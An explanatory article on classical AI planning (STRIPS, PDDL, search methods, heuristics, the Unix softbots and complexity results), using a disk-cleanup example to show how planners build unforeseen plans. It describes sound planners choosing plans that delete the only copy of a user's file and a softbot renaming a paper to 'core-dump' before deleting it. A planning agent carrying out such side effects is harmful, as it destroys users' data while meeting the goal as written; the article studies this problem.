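# How AI planners combine known actions into new plans, and why the results can be unpredictable and unsafe

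## What is an AI planner?

An AI planner is a computer program that finds a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. The user describes the current situation, states the condition that should hold at the end, and lists the available actions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field, called automated planning, back to about 1966, when engineers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. People have since used planners in logistics, manufacturing, spacecraft control and the running of computer systems.

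A planner is useful because nobody has to write the sequence of actions in advance, so it can handle problems its programmers never thought about. But this also means its plan can surprise the user or include a step the user would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

### Scripts and planners

Most software that acts on a computer's files is a script rather than a planner. A script is a program whose steps a programmer fixed beforehand. For example, a clean-up script might compress the old logs and then empty the temporary folder. The programmer's goal is to keep space free on the disk, but the script doesn't contain that goal. It runs the same steps in the same order every night, whether or not the disk is short of space, and ends after the last step even if the disk is still too full.

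An AI planner is given a goal and works out a sequence of actions to achieve it. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the softbot, a planning agent at the University of Washington that acted through software commands. The paper contrasts it with ordinary scripts, which have a "rigid control flow" that a programmer settles in advance. The softbot's planner instead took a logical expression of what the user wanted, searched a library of action descriptions, and put together a sequence that would bring it about. For example, a user could ask for all of a certain researcher's technical reports that the user did not already have. The file-transfer program ftp cannot do this, because it has no record of what is on the user's own disk. The planner could combine a check of the local files with ftp commands for the missing reports, although nobody had written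 a program for that task. When a new internet service appeared, the programmers had to write a description of it and some rules to guide the search, and the planner could then use it in any plan where it helped.

A planner can also use scripts as actions. In an early technical note, *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) acknowledged that many problems need no search, because a specialised program can solve them directly. They proposed treating such programs as actions available to the planner and using search to find ways to chain them. A twenty-line compression script, for example, is then a single step. Planning researchers call such a step a primitive action, meaning one that the agent can take directly, however complex its internal workings.

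### States, actions and goals

To reason about actions, a program needs a description of the world they act on. A *state* describes the world at one moment as the set of facts that are true then. A *fluent* is a single fact that actions can make true or false, such as "this file exists". A fluent is true if it is in the state and false otherwise.

Each primitive action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The *action model* is the full list of actions with their preconditions and effects. People write it or, more recently, programs learn it from data, so it may be incomplete or wrong. The *goal* is the condition that must hold when the plan ends. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Some planners leave the order of actions open where it makes no difference.

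The standard way to write down a planning problem comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) present it as a program that searches for "some composition of operators" to turn one description of the world into another. It was first used with Shakey, a wheeled robot at the same institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. For Shakey to push object *k* from place *m* to place *n*, for example, the robot and the object must both be at *m*. To represent the result of the push, the program removes those two facts from its description of the world and adds that the robot is at *n* and the object is at *n*.

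The original STRIPS used full first-order logic, which made the exact meaning of its action descriptions hard to pin down, and later researchers cut it back to plain true-or-false facts. In this simpler version, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, set out, a planning problem has four parts, written (F, I, A, G):

- F is a finite set of fluents.
- I, the initial state, is the set of those fluents that are true at the start.
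- A is a finite set of actions. Each action *a* has a precondition list Pre(*a*), an add list Add(*a*) and a delete list Del(*a*), all drawn from F.
- G, the goal, is a set of fluents that must be true at the end.

One rule gives the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

δ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∖ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), provided that Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*

The agent can take an action only if every precondition is among the facts now true. Taking the action removes everything on its delete list from those facts and then adds everything on its add list. If a precondition is missing, there is no next state. A sequence of actions is a plan when the rule allows each action in turn and the final state contains every fluent in G. The final state may also contain any other fluents.

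The order of removing and adding matters when a fact is on both lists. Suppose the robot pushes a box from place *a* to place *a*, which is pointless but permitted. The action then both removes and adds the fact that the box is at *a*. Removing first leaves the box at *a*, while adding first, as in Aiello and Georgievski's lecture notes, leaves it with no location. Removing first is more sensible and is still in use. *Towards Numerical TOHTN Planning with SMT-based HTN-SAT Encoding* (2026) computes its new states this way.

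The rule also means that any fact an action's lists leave out stays the same. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as proving a theorem, and the programmer had to add axioms for what each action did *not* change, for example that boxes stay put when the robot drives across the room. Nilsson and Fikes removed the need for these axioms by listing only the facts that an action affects. This saves a lot of work, since most actions leave most of the world unchanged. But if someone forgets to list an effect, the planner makes its plans as if that effect did not exist.

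Planning changes the planner's description of the world without moving a robot or touching a file. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished operators, which make these changes, from the routines that later carry out the actions. A planner can simulate deleting a file thousands of times before anything happens on the disk.

Programmers write one description for each kind of action instead of listing every possible action. The description of pushing, for example, has blanks for the object and the places it is pushed from and to, and the planner fills them in. In Aiello and Georgievski's example of loading containers onto trucks, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single "load" description covers 45 million possible actions.

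Most planners now accept problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do. The committee deliberately left out advice about which actions to use for which goals.

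### What classical planning takes for granted

The rule above gives exactly one next state for each action, which is reasonable only in a fairly predictable world. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) list the usual assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing changes the world except the agent's own actions, and each action happens in one indivisible step with completely predictable effects.

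Aiello and Georgievski add some simplifications that are easier to overlook. The planner has no explicit clock, so it treats an action that takes a second the same as one that takes a week. A plan either satisfies the goal or does not, and the simplest form of classical planning does not rank the plans that satisfy it.

Real computer systems routinely break these assumptions. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) points out that no agent can know the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach, and that what it does know becomes outdated as people log in and out, rename files and delete them. The paper's solution is to let each fact be true, false or "unknown", and to include actions whose only effect is to find something out. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) describes two other ways to relax the assumptions. Conformant planning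 handles an incompletely known starting state and uncertain effects. Conditional planning allows plans with branches and loops that depend on what the agent learns while carrying them out.

The classical version is still the natural place to start. It is simple enough to check by hand, and if a plan turns out badly in a world that meets all its assumptions, the cause cannot be missing information or bad luck.

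### A disk that is too full

A small problem on a single computer shows all the parts at work. It adapts a task that Weld and Etzioni posed for a softbot, bringing disk use below 90%. In this example, a 100 GB disk holds 95 GB of data. The goal is to get below 90 GB, so the agent has to free more than 5 GB.

The available actions can affect only three files. The file *results* takes up 8 GB, has no other copy, and is irreplaceable. The file *logs* takes up 6 GB, or 2 GB when compressed. It has no backup, but nobody would miss it. The file *video* takes up 3 GB and already has a copy on tape. The other files take up 78 GB.

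The agent has four kinds of action. It can delete a file from the disk, compress *logs* (the other two files do not compress), archive a file to tape without removing the disk copy, and retrieve a file from tape.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Disk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | file is on disk | file is off disk | file is on disk | falls by the file's current size |
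| Compress *logs* | *logs* is on disk; *logs* is uncompressed | *logs* is compressed | *logs* is uncompressed | falls by 4 GB |
| Archive a file | file is on disk | file is on tape | nothing | no change |
| Retrieve a file | file is on tape; file is off disk | file is on disk | file is off disk | rises by the file's current size |

In strict STRIPS, a precondition can require that a fact be present but not that one be absent. "Off disk" therefore has to be its own fact, even though it only means "not on disk". The same goes for "uncompressed".

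The last column of the table does not fit into STRIPS, because disk use is a number and the goal "below 90 GB" is a comparison, whereas a STRIPS goal can only be a set of facts. Using a separate fact for every possible level of use ("the disk holds 95 GB", "the disk holds 91 GB") and a separate version of each action for every level would work, but it would be very clumsy. Numeric planning handles this more neatly. A state consists of the set of true facts and a value for each number, and preconditions and goals may compare those numbers with others. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended PDDL as researchers turned to realistic problems with time and limited resources.

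Tracking storage is a typical use of numeric planning. *WORKSWORLD* (Paul and Regli, 2026) uses a numeric planner to lay out data pipelines across several computing sites, with the storage at each site counted in megabytes. In the paper's definition, an action's effect may set, increase or decrease a number. If numbers can grow without limit, a planner may run forever on a problem that has no solution. This can't happen in the disk example, because three files in a handful of conditions can produce only a handful of totals.

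At the start, all three files are on disk, *video* is also on tape, *logs* is uncompressed, and disk use is 95 GB. Suppose the agent compresses *logs*, which it can do because both preconditions hold. The fact "*logs* is compressed" replaces "*logs* is uncompressed", and disk use falls to 91 GB. The goal requires disk use below 90 GB, so compressing *logs* is not a plan by itself. Suppose the agent then deletes *video*, which the rule allows because the file is on disk. This removes the disk copy but leaves the tape copy, and disk use falls to 88 GB. The goal now holds, so the two steps together are a plan, and most users would be happy with it.

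The check behind that verdict tested the preconditions of two actions and compared one number with 90. The model includes a fact for whether a file is on tape, but none for whether a file is irreplaceable or whether anybody would miss it.

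## How does search build a plan that nobody wrote?

In the disk example, someone proposed compressing *logs* and deleting *video*, and the rule only confirmed that the two steps work. A planner has to find the steps itself. It searches by generating candidate plans, or parts of plans, in a systematic order and testing them until one reaches the goal. Planners differ mainly in where they begin. Some start from the present state, some from the goal, and others from a nearly empty plan, filling in what is missing.

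### Forward from the starting state

Forward search finds every action whose preconditions hold in the starting state and computes the state that each one leads to. If one of these new states satisfies the goal, the search can stop. Otherwise it repeats the process from each of them. On the overfull disk, the agent can take seven actions at the start:

| First action | Disk use afterwards | Below 90 GB? |
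|---|---|---|
| Delete *results* | 87 GB | yes |
| Delete *logs* | 89 GB | yes |
| Delete *video* | 92 GB | no |
| Compress *logs* | 91 GB | no |
| Archive *results* | 95 GB | no |
| Archive *logs* | 95 GB | no |
| Archive *video* | 95 GB | no |

The agent cannot retrieve anything yet, because *video* is the only file on tape and it is still on the disk.

Two of the seven actions each reach the goal on their own. A planner that stops at the first success will delete either *results* or *logs*, and the goal does not specify that it should choose the file nobody would miss.

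Suppose the planner carries on to the second level anyway. Five states have not reached the goal. One of them, the result of archiving *video*, is identical to the starting state, because *video* already has a tape copy. A planner that remembers the states it has seen can drop it. From the other four, the second step gives these results:

| First action | Second actions that reach the goal | Second actions that do not |
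|---|---|---|
| Delete *video* | delete *results* (84 GB), delete *logs* (86), compress *logs* (88) | archive *results* or *logs* (92), retrieve *video* (95) |
| Compress *logs* | delete *results* (83), delete *logs* (89), delete *video* (88) | archive any of the three files (91) |
| Archive *results* | delete *results* (87), delete *logs* (89) | delete *video* (92), compress *logs* (91), archive any file (95) |
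| Archive *logs* | delete *results* (87), delete *logs* (89) | delete *video* (92), compress *logs* (91), archive any file (95) |

The table covers 26 two-step sequences, ten of which are plans. One is to archive *results* and then delete it from the disk, which a careful person might well do. Compressing *logs* and deleting *video* appears twice, once in each order. Compressing *logs* and then deleting it also counts as a plan, although the first step is unnecessary.

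Searching level by level like this is called breadth-first search. It finds the shortest plans first, but it must store every state it reaches. Depth-first search follows one sequence as far as it can and goes back to an earlier choice only when it reaches a dead end. It needs much less memory, but it may return a long plan when a short one exists.

Both versions spend time on actions that have nothing to do with the goal. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of an agent that needs one particular key from a set of ten. Plain forward search may try picking up each of the ten.

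### Backward from the goal

Backward search starts with the goal and looks for an action that could have come last. It then works out what must have been true just before that action. This step is called regression. For a goal *G* and an action *a* that makes at least one fact in *G* true and none of them false, the rule is:

R(*G*, *a*) = (*G* ∖ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*)

The planner removes from the goal the facts that action *a* makes true and adds the preconditions of *a*. It then repeats the process with this new goal. When everything in the current goal is true in the starting state, the chosen actions form a plan, in the reverse of the order in which they were chosen.

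*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) illustrates the rule with a box-fetching task. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms. The goal is to have the box in room 1. Pushing the box through the door would achieve that, but the robot and the box must both be in room 2 first, so that becomes the new goal. The box is already there. The robot can get there by going through the door, which requires it to be in room 1, where it starts. The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box back into room 1.

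STRIPS mixed the two directions. It worked backward to choose an action. Once that action's preconditions held, it applied the action to its description of the world and continued from the new state.

Regression also works with numbers. Deleting *video* frees 3 GB, so disk use must be below 93 GB before the deletion to be below 90 GB after it. Disk use starts at 95 GB, so the planner needs an earlier step. Compressing *logs* first frees 4 GB, so disk use only has to be below 97 GB before that step, which is true at the start. The planner never considers archiving, because archiving neither lowers disk use nor supplies a fact that deleting or compressing requires.

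Backward search considers fewer irrelevant actions, but Aiello and Georgievski report that planners use forward search more often. Estimates of how much work remains matter a great deal, and they are harder to make for a regressed goal such as "below 93 GB, with *video* on disk" because it describes many possible states rather than one.

### Leaving the order open

Partial-order planning searches through unfinished plans instead of states. The best-known early algorithm of this kind is SNLP, which McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, built on an older planner called NONLIN. The search begins with a plan that has only two dummy steps. "Start" makes all the facts of the starting state true, and "finish" has the goal as its preconditions. A precondition that nothing in the plan supplies yet is an *open goal*. The planner then repeats this cycle:

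1. It picks an open goal and finds a way to supply it, from the starting state, from a step already in the plan, or from a new step. A new step brings its own preconditions, which become open goals.
2. It records a *causal link*, a note that one step supplies a certain fact to another.
3. It looks for *threats*. A threat is a step that would make a linked fact false and could fall between the step that supplies the fact and the step that needs it. The planner removes the threat by moving that step before the supplier or after the user of the fact.

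Suppose the goal is to have the file *results* on tape and off the disk. The planner adds an archive step to put the file on tape and a delete step to remove it from the disk. Both steps need the file to be on disk, and "start" supplies that fact. But the delete step threatens the link from "start" to the archive step, because a deleted file can't be archived. Nothing can come before "start", so the planner puts the deletion after the archiving. It finds this safe order by protecting a precondition, without any rule about backups. Weld and Etzioni later adapted this threat check to protect things the user cares about.

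When a plan compresses *logs* and deletes *video*, neither step interferes with the other. The planner leaves their order open, so it needs only one plan where forward search generated two.

Sometimes a threat cannot be removed. Suppose the planner has tried to free space by deleting *logs*, but the goal also requires *logs* to stay on disk. The deletion would have to come before "start" or after "finish", and both are impossible. The planner then *backtracks*, which means it returns to the latest choice that still has untried options, removes what it added there and tries something else, such as deleting *video*.

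UCPOP, a successor to SNLP, uses the same method but allows richer descriptions of actions and goals. For example, an action's effects can depend on the circumstances, and a goal can cover every file in a directory.

### Soundness and completeness

A planner is *sound* if every plan it produces reaches the goal, provided the action model is correct. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Aiello and Georgievski's forward and backward algorithms have both properties, and so does SNLP.

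Completeness depends on how a planner searches through its choices. A depth-first planner could archive *video* repeatedly, returning to the same state each time, and never try the actions that would help. Remembering past states solves this problem on the example disk because the number of possible states is finite.

Even with these guarantees, a sound planner may return any of the twelve plans in the two tables, including those that destroy the only copy of *results*, because all twelve reach the goal. The guarantees also don't ensure an answer in reasonable time. Etzioni and Weld acknowledged this for their softbot, though they had not found speed to be a problem in practice. They gave the planner extra rules for which options to prefer and which dead ends to avoid.

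### Estimating the distance to the goal

A *heuristic* is a method for estimating how far a state is from the goal, so that the search can try the most promising states first. Modern planners compute these estimates automatically from the action descriptions. One of the most successful ways is to ignore the delete lists.

In a variation on the box-fetching example, a third room lies beyond room 2. The robot starts in room 1 and the box in room 2, but this time the goal is for them to swap rooms. The shortest plan has three actions: the robot goes to room 2, pushes the box into room 1, moving there with it, and returns to room 2.

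Now suppose actions add facts but never remove any. After going to room 2, the robot counts as being in both rooms. After the push, the box is in room 1, and the robot still counts as being in room 2. The simplified problem therefore takes two actions, so the estimate for the starting state is 2.

The estimate is too low, but it is still useful. After the first move, the robot and the box are both in room 2, and the planner has four options:

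| Next action | Estimated distance afterwards | True distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to room 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Go to room 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Push the box into room 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push the box into room 3 | 2 | 3 |

The planner picks the push into room 1, and one more move completes the plan. It never has to explore room 3.

Simplified problems are much easier because no action can undo another. If no precondition requires a fact to be false, a program can determine in polynomial time whether a plan exists. Finding the shortest simplified plan is still hard, so planners usually find a reasonably short one and count its actions.

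The heuristic of Fast Forward (FF), a planner that entered the International Planning Competition in 2000, works this way. FF remained the strongest planner for years, according to *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026), which ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same modern machines, with 30 minutes per task. HSP, from 1998, solved 37 tasks and FF solved 537. The 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved the most, 953. Faster computers cannot explain the improvement, since every planner ran on the same hardware.

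LAMA is a configuration of Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. It combines the FF heuristic with *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the robot example, "robot in room 2" is a landmark because the robot must be there to reach the box. According to *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), the 2011 configuration first uses a greedy search, which follows the lowest estimate, to find a plan quickly. It then spends the remaining time looking for better plans with weighted A*, which also counts the cost of the steps so far.

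The method remains competitive. Lequen and colleagues note that in the 2023 competition LAMA still came fourth of 22 in the track that rewards good plans and beat every entrant in the track that rewards speed. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 entries in the classical tracks. Ragnarok, which combines several search methods, won the track that required the lowest-cost plans possible. Scorpion Maidu and Levitron won the track that allowed higher-cost plans. In that track, a planner's score for a task was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of its own plan, so a side effect changed the score only if the cost included it.

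Researchers are still improving both the search and the estimates. *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025) speeds up the choice of which state to explore next. Its planner, Nebula, solved 145 tasks from the 2018 competition, more than any other planner in the comparison. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), language models wrote heuristics that matched or beat 19 existing ones on problems from the 2023 competition.

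### Rodney and the Internet Softbot

In the robot and disk examples, a person could probably find the plan in less time than it takes to describe the problem. Rodney, the first of the University of Washington's softbots, worked with a real operating system. By the time Etzioni and colleagues wrote their paper, Rodney's programmers had described more than forty UNIX commands as actions. A user could ask it, for instance, to compress at midnight every file larger than 10 megabytes that had not changed for more than a week.

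Rodney had four parts. A goal manager took requests and called the planner when there was something to do. The planner built plans using a modified version of SNLP. A model manager stored the program's records about the machine and the descriptions of the commands. The executor sent commands to UNIX and interpreted the output.

The planner had too little information about the machines it worked on to complete every plan before acting. It could not prepare a branch for every possibility when nobody could list the possibilities in advance, as on an unfamiliar remote machine. Guessing and replanning after each wrong guess made little sense when the task was to locate a file, because the planner would have to guess the location it was supposed to find. Etzioni and colleagues therefore had Rodney alternate between planning and acting. At the start of each cycle, it could carry out one or more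 steps of the unfinished plan and use the results to plan the rest. For example, listing a directory could reveal new files, each of which became an option for the next step.

Etzioni and colleagues concede that carrying out steps early "plays havoc" with SNLP's soundness and completeness. Once Rodney has executed a command, it can no longer change that command's place in the order, and the files it discovers may open up options that were not part of the earlier search. Backtracking also becomes riskier. Rodney can safely drop a step it has only planned, but going back to an earlier choice does not restore a file that a command has already deleted.

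The Internet Softbot extended this design to network services. Etzioni and Weld (1995) break down its code in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*. The planner, called XII and based on UCPOP, took up about 25%. Descriptions of commands, services, people and machines, together with search rules, took up about 30%. The task manager, which scheduled the work, took up 10%, and the store of observations another 25%. The remaining 10% was supporting code.

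The store of observations also helped the softbot decide when to stop looking. The internet was too large for it to assume that it had seen everything, but it could conclude that it had seen everything on a single topic. After consulting an airline reservation system, for example, it could treat its list of flights between two cities as complete. If it then received notice of a new flight, it withdrew that conclusion and looked again.

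One of the softbot's examples shows how a planner joins tools that nobody designed to work together. Suppose a user wants the e-mail address of David McAllester, a co-author of SNLP. An internet service called netfind could look up addresses, but it needed the person's name and their city or institution. The softbot's action model listed this information as a precondition of using netfind. If the institution was missing, finding it became an open goal, and the planner looked for an action that could supply it. A search of bibliographic databases could, because a technical report by McAllester would show where he worked. The resulting plan was to search the bibliographies, read off the institution and pass it to netfind.

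The softbot could also try another approach when a step failed. If it could not find a graduate student's telephone number, it could identify the student's office-mates and look up theirs, because its programmers had given it the rule that office-mates share a telephone.

### What is new in a new plan

The softbot combined two existing tools, the bibliographic search and netfind, in a new way. Programmers had described each tool as an action, listing a person's institution among the effects of the bibliographic search and among the preconditions of netfind. The planner could match the effect to the precondition even if no programmer had ever thought of using a bibliography to find an e-mail address.

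The action model limits how inventive a planner can be. The planner cannot use a command that the model leaves out, or deliberately exploit an effect that the model doesn't list. To solve the disk problem, a person might buy a second disk or move some files to another computer. The planner will never propose either, because its model contains no such actions. It may, however, use any action in the model for any purpose that the action's description allows.

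Etzioni and colleagues ran into a case of this with Rodney. Suppose a user asks it to find the file named *core-dump*. The request only requires that some file have this name, so a planner could satisfy it by renaming the user's paper, *paper.tex*, to *core-dump*. If the next step is to delete *core-dump*, the paper is gone. The rename command would have worked as described, and the plan would have met the goal as written. The programmers dealt with this by marking some goals as things to find out, which meant the planner had to find the answer without changing the fact in question.

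### Storing a plan as a new action

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson extended STRIPS so that it could save a plan as a *macro-operator*, a compound action for use in later plans. This avoids repeating the search for a useful sequence that has already been found.

To be of much use, the saved plan must work for other objects too. The box-fetching plan refers to a particular box, door and pair of rooms. Fikes and colleagues explain that replacing each name with its own variable doesn't quite work, because the box's starting and final rooms would still be tied to the two rooms of the original task. The robot could just as well push the box onward into a third room. If an action in another plan works only in one particular room, that room's name has to stay.

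Their program therefore gave every occurrence of a name its own variable. It then went back over the reasoning that showed each action's preconditions were true, and linked or fixed variables only where this reasoning required it. In the box example, the room that the robot enters must be the room where the box is. The robot's starting room and the box's final room can be any rooms with suitable doors, so the saved action covers more cases than the original plan.

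This kind of generalisation can go wrong. For example, a plan might push one box to one place and a second box to another. If a later problem uses the same box for both variables, the macro-operator appears to put that box in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues prevented this by recording that the first result still holds only if the two boxes are different.

STRIPS also used a triangle table to record which steps supplied facts to which later steps. If a new problem needed only some of the results of a saved seven-step plan, STRIPS could therefore remove the steps that did not contribute. In one of the paper's examples, three steps remained.

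The researchers tested the method on five problems in a model of the robot's seven-room environment. STRIPS solved them in order and could use what it had saved from the earlier ones:

| Problem | Time without macro-operators (min:s) | Time with macro-operators (min:s) | Actions in the plan found with macro-operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 3:05 | 4 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 6 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 5 |
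| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 6 |
| 5 | not solved | 9:13 | 11 |

STRIPS had nothing to reuse on the first problem, and reuse helped only a little on the third. It could not solve the fifth problem from primitive actions alone, but with macro-operators it built an eleven-action plan by joining the saved plans from problems 3 and 4. Because each saved plan counted as one large step, STRIPS had far fewer choices to make than the plan's length would suggest.

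Saved plans also helped when something went wrong in the real world. Before each action, a program called PLANEX looked for the shortest remaining part of the plan that would reach the goal from the current state. It could skip steps that were no longer needed and repeat steps that had failed. If the robot found a door locked, PLANEX could sometimes substitute a different room in the plan and send the robot another way.

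Some of these ideas are still in use. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a 2026 conference paper that combines regression with replacing particular objects with variables. The resulting program learns general strategies from example plans and, according to the post, beats the state of the art.

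## Why is it hard to foresee which plan will come out?

Even when a planner is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same plan for the same problem, its user may be unable to predict that plan. On the example disk, the user could work it out by hand because two short tables cover the plans of one or two steps. Larger problems can have far too many plans to list, and there may be no quick way to calculate which one the planner will return. A tiny change in the problem can also lead to a different plan. Sometimes the planner is also better at the task than the person trying to predict its plan.

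### Too many plans to list

If a planner can choose from ten actions at every step, there are 10 possible sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10²⁰ of twenty steps. A computer that tested a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to test all the twenty-step sequences. The truck-loading example from Aiello and Georgievski has millions of choices instead of ten.

The planner doesn't have to check as many possibilities as these figures imply, because many sequences lead to the same state, and twenty fluents allow only 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Heuristics narrow the search further. But none of this helps a person predict the result without a computer.

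A large share of the sequences may also be plans. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents Planalyst, a program for problems that can have trillions of plans. Planalyst turns a planning problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each plan up to a chosen length. It then rewrites the formula so that the solutions are easy to count.

This allows some useful forecasts even when nobody can predict which plan will come out. A user could ask whether any plan up to a certain length deletes a particular file, whether every such plan does, or what share of them do. The first question is NP-complete, which roughly means that a computer can quickly verify a "yes" when given such a plan, but nobody knows a method that always finds the answer quickly. Counting the plans is #P-complete, which experts consider harder still.

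A person can count the plans for the example disk. Five of the twelve plans in the two tables delete *results*, four of them without archiving it first. The planner does not pick a plan at random, so the user's chance of losing the file is not necessarily one in three. A planner that stops at the first successful plan might choose one of those four every time.

A process can involve large numbers and still be easy to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a coin that starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without following each turn. If planning had a shortcut like this, we could foresee the plan no matter how many sequences were possible.

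### The search for a shortcut

Nobody knows a shortcut that works for planning in general, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) provides the main evidence. It shows that just deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in the simplified version of STRIPS.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for all the others.

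Planning needs so little memory because a program can check for a plan one half at a time. A problem with *n* fluents has at most 2ⁿ states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, because cutting out the steps between the two visits would make it shorter, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether a plan of that length leads from state A to state B, the program tries every possible halfway state M and checks in the same way whether A leads to M and M leads to B. With 30 fluents the plan could have about a billion steps, but after 30 halvings each check concerns a single action. The program only has to remember about 30 halfway states at a time, but trying all the possible ones can take an enormous amount of time.

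Bylander showed that planning is also as hard as anything else in PSPACE by using STRIPS actions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Some facts record the symbol on each square of the tape, and others record the machine's position and internal state. Three actions carry out each step of the machine: one combines the current position, state and symbol into a single fact, one writes the new symbol, and one moves the machine along the tape. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists if and only if the machine accepts.

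Each of these actions has at most two preconditions and two effects. The actions in the disk example are just as simple, apart from their effect on disk use. So a planning problem can be very hard even when each action is easy to understand.

The construction also shows that planning can be hard even when the planner has no choices to make. If the Turing machine is deterministic, the planner can take only one action at each step, so it can follow only one sequence. But that sequence can continue for exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a general way to find out where it ends that is much quicker than following it.

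Bylander found some easy cases, but only under severe restrictions. In one, every action has a single effect and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of the classic block-stacking problem fits this case, because a planner can always unstack all the blocks and then build the required towers. Bylander left open exactly how hard planning is when every action has one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working on such questions three decades later in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026).

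A plan can be very long and still be easy to foresee. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) observe in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that a computer can calculate the length quickly but needs exponential time to write out the whole plan. But the moves follow a simple pattern, and a person who knows it can predict every one.

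### When no method can always answer

The results so far apply to problems with a finite number of possible facts. Some planning languages also allow function symbols, which build new names out of old ones. For example, if *backup(f)* names a backup of file *f*, then *backup(backup(f))* names a backup of that backup, and so on without end.

Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable in such languages, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every problem whether a plan exists. A complete planner will find a plan if there is one, but if there is none it may search forever, and no general method can detect every such case. Plan existence remains undecidable even if actions never make a fact false and have at most one precondition each. It is decidable if there are no function symbols and only finitely many objects.

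*Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) contains an earlier undecidability result, for a partial-order planner called TWEAK. Chapman showed that TWEAK's language can represent any Turing machine and its input, but described this theorem as "weaker than it may appear". The proof needs an infinite starting state to represent the machine's tape, and no real user would supply one. Also, each choice in these problems is easy, and the planner never has to backtrack. The problems are hard because the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long.

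Chapman wondered whether the problem would become decidable with a finite starting state. Erol and colleagues found that when the language has infinitely many names for objects, the problem is decidable if actions never make facts false or require them to be false, and undecidable otherwise.

### What these results mean in practice

Bylander's result is about whether a plan exists, but a user wants to know which plan the planner will return. Predicting a complete planner's output on every problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, because a correct prediction would also answer that question. A particular planner may still be predictable on a particular problem.

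The result also shows that planning is slow only if some problems in PSPACE cannot be solved in polynomial time. Nearly everyone in the field believes such problems exist, but nobody has proved it. The undecidability results do not depend on any such assumption.

These results all concern the worst case. They mean that any method will struggle with some problems, but those may not be the ones people want to solve. Bylander mentions separate work showing that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Aiello and Georgievski warn that the worst case may be a very poor guide to a typical problem in a specific domain. Levitron's success on past competition tasks suggests that typical planning problems are easier than the worst ones. Looking for plans of limited length is also easier. Speck and colleagues describe that problem as NP-complete if the limit grows only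 polynomially with the size of the problem.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, and the time needed to check it depends mainly on its length. So a user who could not have predicted a ten-step plan can still read it before letting the agent carry it out. This works less well when the plan has a million steps or the user does not know which steps are dangerous.

### Ties and small changes

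On the example disk, a breadth-first planner deletes either *results* or *logs*, whichever it tries first. If it goes through the files in alphabetical order, it deletes *logs*, which does no harm, but if it starts with the largest file, it deletes the only copy of *results*. The alphabetical planner would also delete the irreplaceable file if it were named *data*.

Asking for the shortest plan does not help, because both plans have one step. The user could give the actions different weights and ask for the plan with the lowest total, but someone would then have to decide how much each file is worth. Weld and Etzioni let their agent accept any plan that reached the goal and obeyed the stated constraints, partly because an agent may have to examine every plan to be sure of finding the best one.

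Ties occur throughout the search, even with a good heuristic. A\*, a standard search method, ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus the estimated cost from there to the goal, and many states can have the same total. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, points out that a description of A\* is incomplete unless it includes a rule for breaking these ties.

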